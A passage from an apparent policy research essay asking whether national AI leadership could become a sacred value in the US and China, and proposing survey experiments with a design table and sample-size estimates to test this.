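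Even if the dialogue met on schedule, it would fall far short of arms control. Washington has also shown little interest in a wider forum. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation rejected global governance of AI in favour of what it called real AI sovereignty (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). But describing AI as a security threat has not prevented talks between the two main rivals, and so far those talks have started with the dangers both countries face.

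### Is AI leadership sacred to anyone?

The American government does not treat its lead in AI as sacred, since it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a share of the revenue. Anyone who held the lead sacred would regard that as a taboo trade-off. But opposing the sale does not show that a person holds the lead sacred, because they may oppose it only for helping China's army.

Some citizens may feel more strongly than their governments do. National pride has driven technological contests before, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study of prestige in the race to the Moon that suggests parallels with AI. In Iran, a minority came to hold nuclear energy sacred within a few decades. But *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people who use a technology every day are harder to persuade that it is a threat, and the same familiarity may keep AI from seeming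 sacred. The belief that humans must stay in control of AI seems more likely to become sacred than national leadership in AI, and it would make a limit on AI easier to accept.

Researchers could find out by adapting the earlier field experiments to ask people in the United States and China whether any benefit could justify their country giving up the lead in AI. A refusal alone would not reveal a sacred value here, because someone who thinks the lead is necessary for survival would also say no. To separate the two groups, researchers could ask those who refuse whether they would still do so if their country were certain to be safe without the lead.

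Each participant would then judge one version of an agreement in which both countries accepted equal limits on AI. A quarter would read the agreement alone, and the rest would read it with one addition.

| How the participant sees AI leadership | Money for their country | Stronger inspections | Rival renounces its own claim to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One benefit among others | More support | A little more support | Little change |
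| Necessary for survival | Little change | More support | A little more support |
| Sacred | Less support and more anger | Little change | Less anger |

In the Iranian survey, 14 percent of participants held nuclear energy sacred. If the same share held AI leadership sacred, researchers would need about 5,700 participants in each country to get 200 people with sacred values for each version. That is roughly three times as many participants as the Iranian survey had. Participants in China might hide unpatriotic answers, so researchers would need to ask indirect questions there, like those in the list experiments on support for the Party.

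A separate experiment could test whether security language creates sacred values. Half the participants would first read an official statement that national survival depends on leading in AI, then everyone would answer the two questions about giving up the lead. If the statement made more people refuse even when safety was certain, it would have turned a security claim into something closer to a sacred value. If it made more people refuse only while they felt unsafe, credible inspections could still change their minds.
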